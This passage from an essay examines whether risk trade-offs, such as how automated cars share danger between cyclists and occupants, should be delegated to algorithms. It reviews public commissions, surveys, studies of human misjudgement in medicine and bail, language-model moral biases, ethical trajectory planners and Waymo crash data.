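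### What public commissions permitted and forbade

A more practical reply is that public bodies can set the terms and companies can then build systems that meet them. Hansson supports part of this in *Seven Myths of Risk*. He wants experts to investigate the facts and options but leave the decision to politics, where people can bargain and consider things that risk analysts can't measure.

The German commission of 2017 and the European expert group of 2020 show what such bodies can do. The German commission set the standard of positive risk balance and accepted the remaining risks that no technology can remove. But it prohibited choosing between possible victims by age, sex or physical condition, and said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating them. Koopman and Widen take this to mean that a car may not kill a pedestrian to save several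 of its occupants.

It isn't clear whether these rules forbid the city's policy. They protect individuals in an unavoidable crash, whereas a car that moves half a metre towards a cyclist slightly changes the risks long before any crash. The commission also didn't say how many car occupants' lives its protection of vulnerable road users was worth.

The European group's rule against more harm to any category of road user is stricter, since it rules out the policy with 16 deaths but allows the one with 17. The group also recommended that automated cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, which might mean leaving cyclists more room than human drivers do. It also wanted a fair way to compensate people whom the cars injure. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission likewise recommended in 2022 that automated cars should not transfer risk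 to vulnerable groups.

A public body can impose limits that a company might never choose for itself. But these bodies were advisory and unelected, and their recommendations have no force unless a legislature or regulator adopts them. They also set only broad limits and left others to decide how much weight to give each risk. An engineer who has read both reports still has to decide how many centimetres to leave between a lorry and a bicycle. A regulator could settle this by publishing a maximum risk for each group and requiring companies to test for it, which would let cyclists object before the cars are on the road.

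### What people say they would accept

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of 1,928 participants in the United States. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. When asked about a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, participants gave a median likelihood of buying a regulated car of 21 out of 100, compared with 59 for an unregulated car.

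Krügel and Uhl's participants behaved less selfishly, since imagining themselves in the self-driving car made little difference to where they positioned it. But they were choosing a lane position with a small chance of a crash, and they didn't have to decide whether to buy anything. What people accept may therefore depend on whether a researcher describes a certain death or a slight change in risk, and slight changes in risk are far more common on real roads.

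In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies on whether people want machines to make such decisions at all. Participants objected to this in driving, medicine, law and war, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well, which suggests that they cared about who was deciding as well as about the result. Limiting the machine to advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce the objection, but a person has no time to consider advice when a car has to brake in half a second.

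People also want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a study by Liu, Yang and Xu that Koopman and Widen cite, people found the risk tolerable if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found similarly high demands in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute these demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average.

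Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for crashes could delay systems that would make roads much safer. If people tolerate few crashes because they overrate their own driving, that is a poor reason to accept the delay. But some of the distrust is reasonable. Hansson points out that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that for non-experts the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. Someone told that a car is 10% safer might sensibly want a wider margin in case the estimate is off.

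Surveys are still evidence about legitimacy. They can show whether people understand a policy, which reasons they find convincing and whether those who bear the risk object more than those who benefit. If almost every cyclist rejected the city's policy after hearing the full figures, the city would have good reason to doubt that it could justify the policy to them. Public resistance can also prevent the use of a system that would save many lives.

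But acceptance isn't enough to make a policy legitimate, because people may accept a policy that they don't understand or that only endangers somebody else. The invented city has ten car occupants for every cyclist. If all the occupants voted for the policy with 16 deaths and all the cyclists voted against it, it would win with 91% of the vote, but the result would not give the cyclists a reason to accept their extra risk.

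## How well people make these decisions

The case for delegation assumes that people make these trade-offs inconsistently and often misjudge the risks. If they made them well, there would be little reason to take the choice away from drivers and surgeons. Studies of governments, doctors, judges and members of the public have mostly confirmed the assumption, though some of the best-known figures are doubtful.

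Inconsistency and misjudgement are different failings. A nurse who thinks a dying patient is stable has a fact wrong, and better predictions would help. A government may know all the facts and still lose lives it could have saved by spending a hundred times as much to prevent one death as another, a problem that better predictions would not fix.

### What governments pay for a year of life

Tammy Tengs, John Graham and their colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis collected published estimates of what it costs to prevent early deaths in the United States. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) covers 587 measures and divides the net cost of each by the years of life it saves.

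| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life.

The team then used national figures for 185 of the measures to estimate how much more the same money could achieve. Tengs later described these figures in a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 1,230,000 years. Tengs estimated that better spending could save around 60,000 more lives a year.

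She compared, for example, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease with controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. The screening cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of the newborns were not screened. The emission controls cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 from the controls to the screening would give the children about 190 more years of life in total, and the people near the plants would lose about three days in total.

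In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2002) found serious faults in the larger calculation. She points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the federal environmental agency had put only 11 of those into force. Yet Tengs said the study treated only 20 of the 185 as not in use, so it must have counted at least 59 rules that nobody had issued as if somebody were paying for them. Tengs explained this by saying that, according to experts she interviewed, companies might have taken some of these steps anyway. Heinzerling thinks this unlikely for such expensive measures. If nobody was spending the money, a government can't redirect it to something else, such as newborn screening.

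She also objects to how the study counted benefits. It left out nonfatal illnesses and reduced the value of future years of life by 5% a year. If a measure saved a 35-year-old who would then live to 77, the last of those 42 years counted as only an eighth of a year. This puts measures against cancer at a disadvantage, because cancer mostly occurs late in life. The list also included some measures more than once, with very different estimates. Controlling arsenic from glass plants appeared at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life, so part of the spread in costs comes from analysts who disagreed about the same rule.

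The figure of 60,000 lives is therefore unreliable. Even the medians in the table are weaker evidence about governments' decisions than they seem, because agencies had rejected many of the most expensive measures, often sensibly, because they cost too much. The remaining evidence is a set of individual cases. According to Tengs, for example, the government adopted a rule on benzene waste that cost $19 million per year of life saved and rejected a safety standard for electricity workers that cost $59,000.

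Finding such mismatches takes only division, not machine learning. Governments may have reasons for some of them. People who live next to a factory didn't choose to breathe its emissions, so a legislature may decide to spend more on protecting them than on protecting people who take a risk for their own benefit. A system trained on past spending would reproduce the mismatches without distinguishing those that can be defended from those that can't.

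### Clinicians against formulas

Doctors and nurses usually have to estimate a risk before they can weigh it. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the standard comparison of expert judgment with formulas. It is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. In each study, researchers checked predictions that an expert made by judgment and predictions calculated with a formula against what happened.

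The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally. Experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. This casts doubt on the assumption that a surgeon's meeting with the patient must improve the prediction.

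Algorithms' advantage over people can shrink when a task is simple. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants' predictions of who would reoffend within two years were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial algorithm that Danaher discusses. But Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether they had been right. A later paper, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reports that algorithms predicted more accurately than people when this feedback was withheld. Judges and surgeons are more like the participants who got no feedback, because they may wait months to learn how a case turned out, if they ever do.

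In 2023 Dana Sax and colleagues published a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California, where nurses sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency. The nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, judged by the care the patients went on to need. They rated patients as more urgent than they were in 28.9% of visits and as less urgent in 3.3%.

The nurses got a third of their decisions wrong, but they made almost nine errors of rating a patient as too urgent for every error in the other direction. Anybody who thinks that missing an emergency is much worse than a false alarm would want a ratio something like that. It is more troubling that only 65.9% of patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment had received one of the two most urgent ratings. Overrating can also harm people, because each patient rated as too urgent may push somebody else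 back in the queue. A system that better distinguished urgent from less urgent patients could reduce both kinds of error.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for this kind of error in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model on emergency visits to predict which patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. The doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was so low that the test would almost certainly find nothing. They also sent home patients with a high predicted risk, some of whom soon had a heart attack or died.

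A hospital that tested too much, perhaps because it earned money from each test, would make only the first mistake. Doctors who make both mistakes must be ranking patients' risk badly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that the doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

The doctors might still have had information the model lacked. To check, the researchers compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer, for reasons unrelated to who came in. High-risk patients who arrived during a shift with more testing were less likely to die, whereas extra testing had no measurable benefit for low-risk patients. If the doctors had been skipping only patients who didn't need a test, the extra tests wouldn't have saved anyone.

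### Outcomes that nobody observes

All comparisons of this kind suffer from the selective labels problem, in which the person's decision determines which outcomes get into the data. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody will know whether he would have turned up in court if released.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains why an analyst can test a model that is stricter than people but has to guess about one that is more lenient. D'Amour once advised a company that made small loans. When the loan officers had approved an application that a model would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. When they had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

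We can calculate how much the comparison depends on what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose that 10% of all defendants were jailed by judges but would have been released by an algorithm, and that the two agreed about everyone else. Count both kinds of error equally. If all of that 10% would have absconded, the algorithm's error rate is 10 percentage points higher than the judges'. If all of them would have come to court, it is 10 points lower. The true difference could be anywhere in between, and more data of the same kind won't narrow the range. In D'Amour's notation, the width of this range is (1 + ℓ) × Pr(D = 1, A = 0), where ℓ is the weight given to a needless refusal relative to a bad approval, D = 1 means that the human decision-maker refused, and A = 0 means that the algorithm would have approved.

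The case for delegation relies on a study of New York judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 41.9%, or instead reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing. "Crime" here includes failing to appear in court, which is the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider.

The study's main check relied on the largely random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

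| | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judge's releases, without the 100 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest | 800 | 75 |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient one and has 31 fewer failures to appear. Jailing the 100 people the algorithm rates most dangerous among the 900 the lenient judge released would prevent 60 failures. Because the lenient judge released all 900, every outcome in the last row is on record.

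This method can show that judges pick the wrong people to jail, but not what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The headline figures involve such releases, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from similar defendants who went free. They then tested how much riskier the jailed defendants would have to be for the gains to disappear. The evidence that judges rank defendants badly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 41.9% figure.

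Outcomes were easier to check in the heart study, because a patient whom a doctor doesn't test can still come back with a heart attack, and the hospital will record it. They are easier still to check in road crashes, since a car's sensors record what happened whatever the car did. Transplants are more like bail, because a hospital can see how long patients survive without a transplant, but it can see how long people live with one only among the patients surgeons chose.

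### Aims that the algorithm ignores

A judge may release a risky defendant despite judging the risk correctly, perhaps because the defendant is 18 and the judge thinks jail would do him lasting harm. An algorithm that predicts only failures to appear will count this as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking other outcomes a judge might care about. They found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities.

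Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later applied a test that was easier for judges to pass, in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. They studied the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, 243,118 in all between 2008 and 2013. They counted a judge as mistaken only if no combination of aims and private information from the courtroom could make the judge's decisions consistent with an accurate view of the risks.

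At least 20% of the judges failed even this test, and about half failed when it was less cautious about false positives. Judges who failed responded too little to the difference between safe and risky defendants, and their clearest mistakes involved the safest and riskiest people. The researchers found no provable mistakes about defendants in the middle, who were the hardest to tell apart.

The result still depends on Rambachan and Ludwig's assumption that a judge's aims vary only with a defendant's race, age or type of charge. Without some limit on aims, they could have found one to justify any decision. A judge who was especially reluctant to jail people with difficult family circumstances might look mistaken if those circumstances also made defendants more likely to miss court.

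They also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who had failed. The result depended on how much harm a needless detention does compared with a missed court date. For some values the rule was clearly better, but over a wide middle range it brought no improvement or made the worst case worse. Researchers can therefore prove that a judge makes systematic mistakes without being able to prove that a rule would do better, again because outcomes are missing. The rule would release people who were detained, and nobody has observed what they do when released.

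*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) adds support from a randomised trial in one court, where judges saw a computed risk score before setting bail only in randomly chosen cases. The score didn't make the judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. That score was a simple one already in use, while the New York researchers had built a more powerful model from a very large set of records. Evidence that one algorithm outperforms judges therefore doesn't show that a court using a different algorithm would get the same result.

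Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that algorithmic advice has so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions. The large gains in the New York study come from a simulation in which the algorithm's recommendations are always followed.

### Harm by acting and harm by standing by

Psychologists have found that people also misjudge risks for reasons other than a lack of data. One is omission bias, a tendency to treat harm caused by an action as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Anyone who only wanted to maximize a child's chance of living should accept the vaccine as long as it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000.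 Many participants refused it unless it killed far fewer than that, and some wouldn't accept any deaths from the vaccine.

Some philosophers would say that this isn't a bias, since many moral traditions hold that killing is worse than letting die. Koopman and Widen draw a similar distinction when they say that a car must not steer into a bystander to save its passengers. But the distinction is much easier to defend on the road than in the vaccine case. A car that swerves moves the danger from one person to another, who can reasonably ask why. The vaccine replaces a larger risk to a child with a smaller risk to the same child, so refusing it benefits only a parent who would rather not feel responsible.

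The same tendency could affect regulators. An official who approves an automated car that later kills someone can expect complaints from the victim's family. If she delays a car that would have prevented 100 deaths, the 100 families won't know that approval would have saved their relatives. RAND's argument about the harm caused by delay is partly an attempt to draw attention to these deaths.

People are also more afraid of dangers that kill many people at once than of dangers that kill the same number separately. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the following 12 months with the pattern of earlier years and estimated that the switch caused about 1,500 additional deaths, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

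The estimate attributes all the excess deaths to people avoiding flying, though other things may have changed on the roads that year. An increase still makes sense, because driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying it. A system that compared the two death rates wouldn't have made this mistake. But the comparison would have left out fear, and some travellers might willingly accept a slightly higher chance of dying to avoid a few hours of terror.

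### When weighing costs against lives counts against you

Some trade-offs offend people even when made well. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2000) describes a hospital manager deciding about a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on other needs. In another, the manager can save either the boy or another equally ill child.

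Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two lives a tragic one. Participants disapproved of a manager who thought for a long time about whether to spend the money to save a boy, even if he saved him in the end, because they thought he should have known the answer at once. When the manager had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took his time.

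The million dollars might have saved several other children if the hospital had spent it on better equipment, but the participants didn't see those children. Whether a trade-off is taboo or tragic therefore depends to some extent on how people describe it. A taxi company will get a fairer hearing if it says it is balancing cyclists' safety against the safety of people in lorries than if it says it is balancing cyclists' safety against journey times. A car's cost function can make both kinds of trade-off. The one in the Google patent, for example, scores hitting a pedestrian and losing a camera view on the same scale.

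This distaste can increase the damages a company has to pay in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested this with several hundred people who were eligible for jury service. They read about a car company that had decided against a safety improvement and whose cars had then killed people. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Economists recommend this comparison and American regulators make it themselves, but the mock jurors tended to punish the company more heavily for having made it. They also awarded larger sums when the company had put a higher value on each life, although a company that uses a higher value will spend more on safety. Viscusi's explanation is that the jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and thought the penalty had to exceed it.

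Holding companies accountable after a crash can therefore discourage the analysis that could have prevented it. Suppose an engineer at the taxi company calculates that a better side sensor would cost £30 million a year and prevent two cyclists' deaths. The company values a prevented death at £10 million, so it declines. After the next death, the family's lawyer will show the jury a document in which the company priced a cyclist's life and decided not to pay. If the engineer had never done the calculation, the cyclist would still have died, but there would be no document. The company would also never have found out whether a £5 million sensor might have worked nearly as well. Bonnefon and colleagues ask companies to look for such problems in advance, but the prospect of a trial like this gives companies a reason not to.

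The judgments of Viscusi's mock jurors were at least partly reasonable. Most people think it is worse to leave a known danger in place than to overlook one, and a company that puts too low a value on lives deserves punishment. The mock jurors also answered alone, without hearing lawyers argue or discussing the case as a real jury would. But if a company is punished more for investigating a risk than for failing to investigate it, its lawyers have good reason to advise against investigating.

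Learning systems make it more tempting for companies to leave safety trade-offs unstated. A lawyer can show a jury a hand-written cost function with a number next to the word "pedestrian", but a network trained on recordings of drivers contains no such number. A company that worries about juries might therefore prefer the network and avoid running simulations that would reveal its trade-offs. The supporters' argument that delegation makes trade-offs explicit holds only if the company isn't better off keeping them vague.

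### Whether learning systems share the failings

The formulas in these studies avoided many human errors because researchers fitted them to outcomes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model on test results rather than on doctors' choices about whom to test. If they had trained it to imitate the doctors, it would have copied their overemphasis on chest pain and applied it to every patient. The taxi planner has this problem because it learned from drivers.

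Language models can pick up human biases both from the human writing they learn from and from developers' later adjustments, which steer them towards answers that people approve of. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025) by giving 22 moral dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good. When somebody could prevent a greater harm only by breaking a moral rule, the models had a stronger preference than the people for doing nothing.

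In a second experiment, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while people did not. If a doctor asked such a model whether to stop a risky treatment, it might say no, and it might also say no if she asked whether to continue. Her patient's care would then depend on how she worded the question. Both tendencies appeared again when the researchers used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

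Cheung and her colleagues also compared models before and after they were adjusted to work as chatbots, and concluded that this adjustment probably caused both biases. That is a little encouraging, since developers can change how they do this. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. People ask chatbots for advice about medical treatment and other dangerous choices, though chatbots don't steer cars or rank patients for liver transplants in the systems compared here.

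The tendency to answer "no" is a plain defect, and developers can find it by phrasing every question both ways. Omission bias is harder to deal with. It would be easy to agree that a model should recommend a vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease it prevents. But training a model to treat acts and omissions alike in every case would also train it to approve of a car swerving into a bystander to save two passengers. Someone therefore has to decide in which cases the bias is a mistake before developers remove it.

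## Whether automated driving lowers risk overall, and for whom

Human drivers' mistakes justify handing over the driving only if automated cars make fewer, and it also matters whether those cars are safer for particular groups, such as cyclists. Researchers can study this in simulation by changing how a car's planner, the software that chooses its path, weighs different people's risk. Commercial robotaxis have real crash records, but nobody outside the companies can experiment with their planners.

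### A planner with fairness in its formula

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich designed a planner to follow the European expert group's recommendations. As they describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the planner repeats four steps many times during a trip:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
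2. It sorts the paths by whether the car can drive them safely and whether the risk stays below a fixed ceiling, the "maximum acceptable risk".
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best available class.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost.

The risk to a road user is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and the planner works out p from that. Harm depends mainly on how sharply the collision changes a person's speed. If A collides with B:

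Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The researchers estimated the constants c from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle and is riding in the same direction at 20 km/h. Her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, so she suffers nearly all the harm. The formula does not include age or sex.

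The cost of a path combines four terms:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **Total risk:** J_B = ΣR_i / n, the average risk to the n road users.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- **The worst-off:** J_M = (max H_i)^γ, which depends on the worst harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i runs from 0 to just under 1 and is higher for someone who caused the danger, for example by running a red light.

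The w's are weights. The preprint prints J_B again as the last term, but its text describes J_R. The minus sign makes the car give less weight to the safety of people responsible for the danger.

As written, this discount can be too large, because the total-risk term, J_B, is an average and the responsibility term, J_R, is a sum. With two road users, the two terms together would reward the car for endangering anyone whose r was above 0.5. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) solves this problem by dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users.

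He includes several principles because each can give absurd results on its own. A car that followed only the equality principle would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them.

### One cyclist, one passenger

Suppose something goes wrong while a car with one passenger is between a cyclist and a lorry. If the car stays on course, it has a 10% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.8. If it moves towards the lorry, the cyclist is safe, but the passenger has a 20% chance of a crash with a harm of 0.5. The table uses weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, and omits the small risk to the lorry driver.

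| | Hold the line | Move towards the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.08 | 0 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.10 |
| J_B | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| J_E | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| J_M if γ = 10 | 0.107 | 0.001 |
| Total cost if γ = 10 | 0.068 | **0.039** |
| J_M if γ = 20 | 0.012 | less than 0.001 |
| Total cost if γ = 20 | **0.035** | 0.039 |

With γ = 10, the car moves towards the lorry because the worst possible injury is then less severe, even though moving increases both total risk and inequality. With γ = 20, it stays on course and the cyclist bears the danger. Geisslinger chose γ by experiment to bring J_M into roughly the same range as the other terms. That choice decides who is put at risk here, though an engineer could easily treat it as a technical adjustment.

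If the cyclist had run a red light and had an r of 0.5, the corrected formula would lower the cost of holding the line by about 0.01, which wouldn't change the decision at γ = 10.

The weights come from Geisslinger's online survey, in which people answered nine questions, each a choice between two ways of dividing risk. After those who clicked through too fast were removed, 247 participants remained. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. The formula could account for all nine answers from 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if answers were random. Most participants were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so the result is hardly a social consensus on how cars should divide risk. But it does show that a public body could use a survey to set these weights.

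Unlike the weights, the ceiling on risk determines whether the planner considers anything besides risk. If at least one path stays below the ceiling, the planner also considers comfort and travel time; otherwise it considers only risk. In one simulation, a car without a ceiling overtook a slow scooter despite oncoming lorries. With a ceiling of one in ten million, the same car stayed behind the scooter.

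A lower risk ceiling isn't always safer. When Geisslinger added a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ to a basic planner, average risk fell by about a third, but tightening the ceiling to 10⁻⁶ raised average risk again by about a fifth. A regulator who set only the ceiling could therefore make the roads more dangerous by setting it too low.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and added up the harm from the resulting crashes. The selfish version counts only the risk to the car itself, and the basic version has no risk term.

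| Version | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to everyone else | Of which pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| All three principles, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
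| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish car, the car with the survey weights more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, but total harm fell by only 2%. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23, while harm to the automated car itself rose by only 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, but most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, who had chosen neither the car nor its settings.

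Giving priority to the worst-off, when used alone, did worse for vulnerable road users than selfishness did, although it may seem the principle most likely to protect a cyclist. It ignores probability, so a car following it will accept a likely crash to avoid a slightly worse one that would almost never happen. Minimising total risk alone protected vulnerable road users nearly as well as the full formula did.

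These results are fragile. Many of the scenes were deliberately difficult, and the other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car, so another vehicle might slowly hit it from behind when a real driver would have braked. The fixed paths also made it impossible to test the responsibility term properly. In the earlier trial, which gave the principles equal weights, the ethical and selfish versions caused similar harm to people outside the car in the simulated crashes, though their estimated risks differed.

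Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) also replied to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may conflict directly in some scenes. Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict, which is why he weighs them. The complaint about context is harder to answer, because the priority for the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society. It needs a separate defence as a rule for steering a car.

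### Risk as the other driver sees it

In *Considering Perspectives*, Leon Tolksdorf and his colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. Part of this objection seems mistaken, because the Munich formula gives a cyclist and a passenger different harms in the same collision. But they are right that uncertainty depends on the point of view. When an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner has the car's exact intended path, while the other driver may not know the car is there.

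Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each encounter, one using the car's uncertainty about the other vehicle and one using the other driver's presumed uncertainty about the car. The collective car minimises the average of the two. In one merging scene, it merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

The collective car bore slightly more risk than the egoistic one to make others safer, but it travelled almost as far. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 simulated scenes, the egoistic car covered 52.3 metres on average and the collective car between 51.7 and 52.0.

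The altruistic car, which gave its passengers' safety no weight, did worst overall. It didn't consistently make others much safer than the collective car did, and at T-junctions it ended up closer to other vehicles than the egoistic car did. This matters to people who want robotaxis to put bystanders first, because ignoring passengers' safety can make the whole street more dangerous.

The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. Real drivers, unlike the simulated ones, might brake for a considerate car or learn that they can cut in front of it.

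### Learning to protect others

Both planners have hand-written formulas for sharing out risk. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, built one that develops its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and adjusts to the rewards and penalties it receives. Their car earned 25 points for arriving, lost 10 for hitting a vehicle and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. They also limited how much risk it could create, using the Munich formulas for harm, total risk, equality and the worst-off. Training looks for the driving policy π that solves

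maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J(π) is the expected reward, D(π) is the expected risk cost and η is the limit. If the car exceeds the limit, the training program raises the penalty for risk until the car changes its behaviour. Because dangerous moments are rare, the program also makes the car practise them more often than they occur.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risks under the strictest limit, compared with those of a standard version that had no ethical cost.

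| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical car was safer than the standard car for everyone, including its own passengers. Li and Okhrin suggest this is because a considerate car gets into fewer dangerous situations. In one test scene, the standard car tried to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road full of oncoming traffic, while the ethical car stayed behind the cyclist.

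But a good objective doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Li and Okhrin also trained two versions of a simpler network with no memory of earlier moments, an ethical one meant to protect others and a selfish one meant to protect only its own car. At all three risk limits they tried, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish one did. A regulator therefore can't rely on reading a learned planner's objective and has to test the finished system.

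### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Change |
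|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Someone injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. It says its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison.

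Automated driving could lower total risk while shifting some of it onto vulnerable people, which is Koopman and Widen's main worry about net risk. Outsiders can check for such a shift using Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Car and cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Car and motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
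| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

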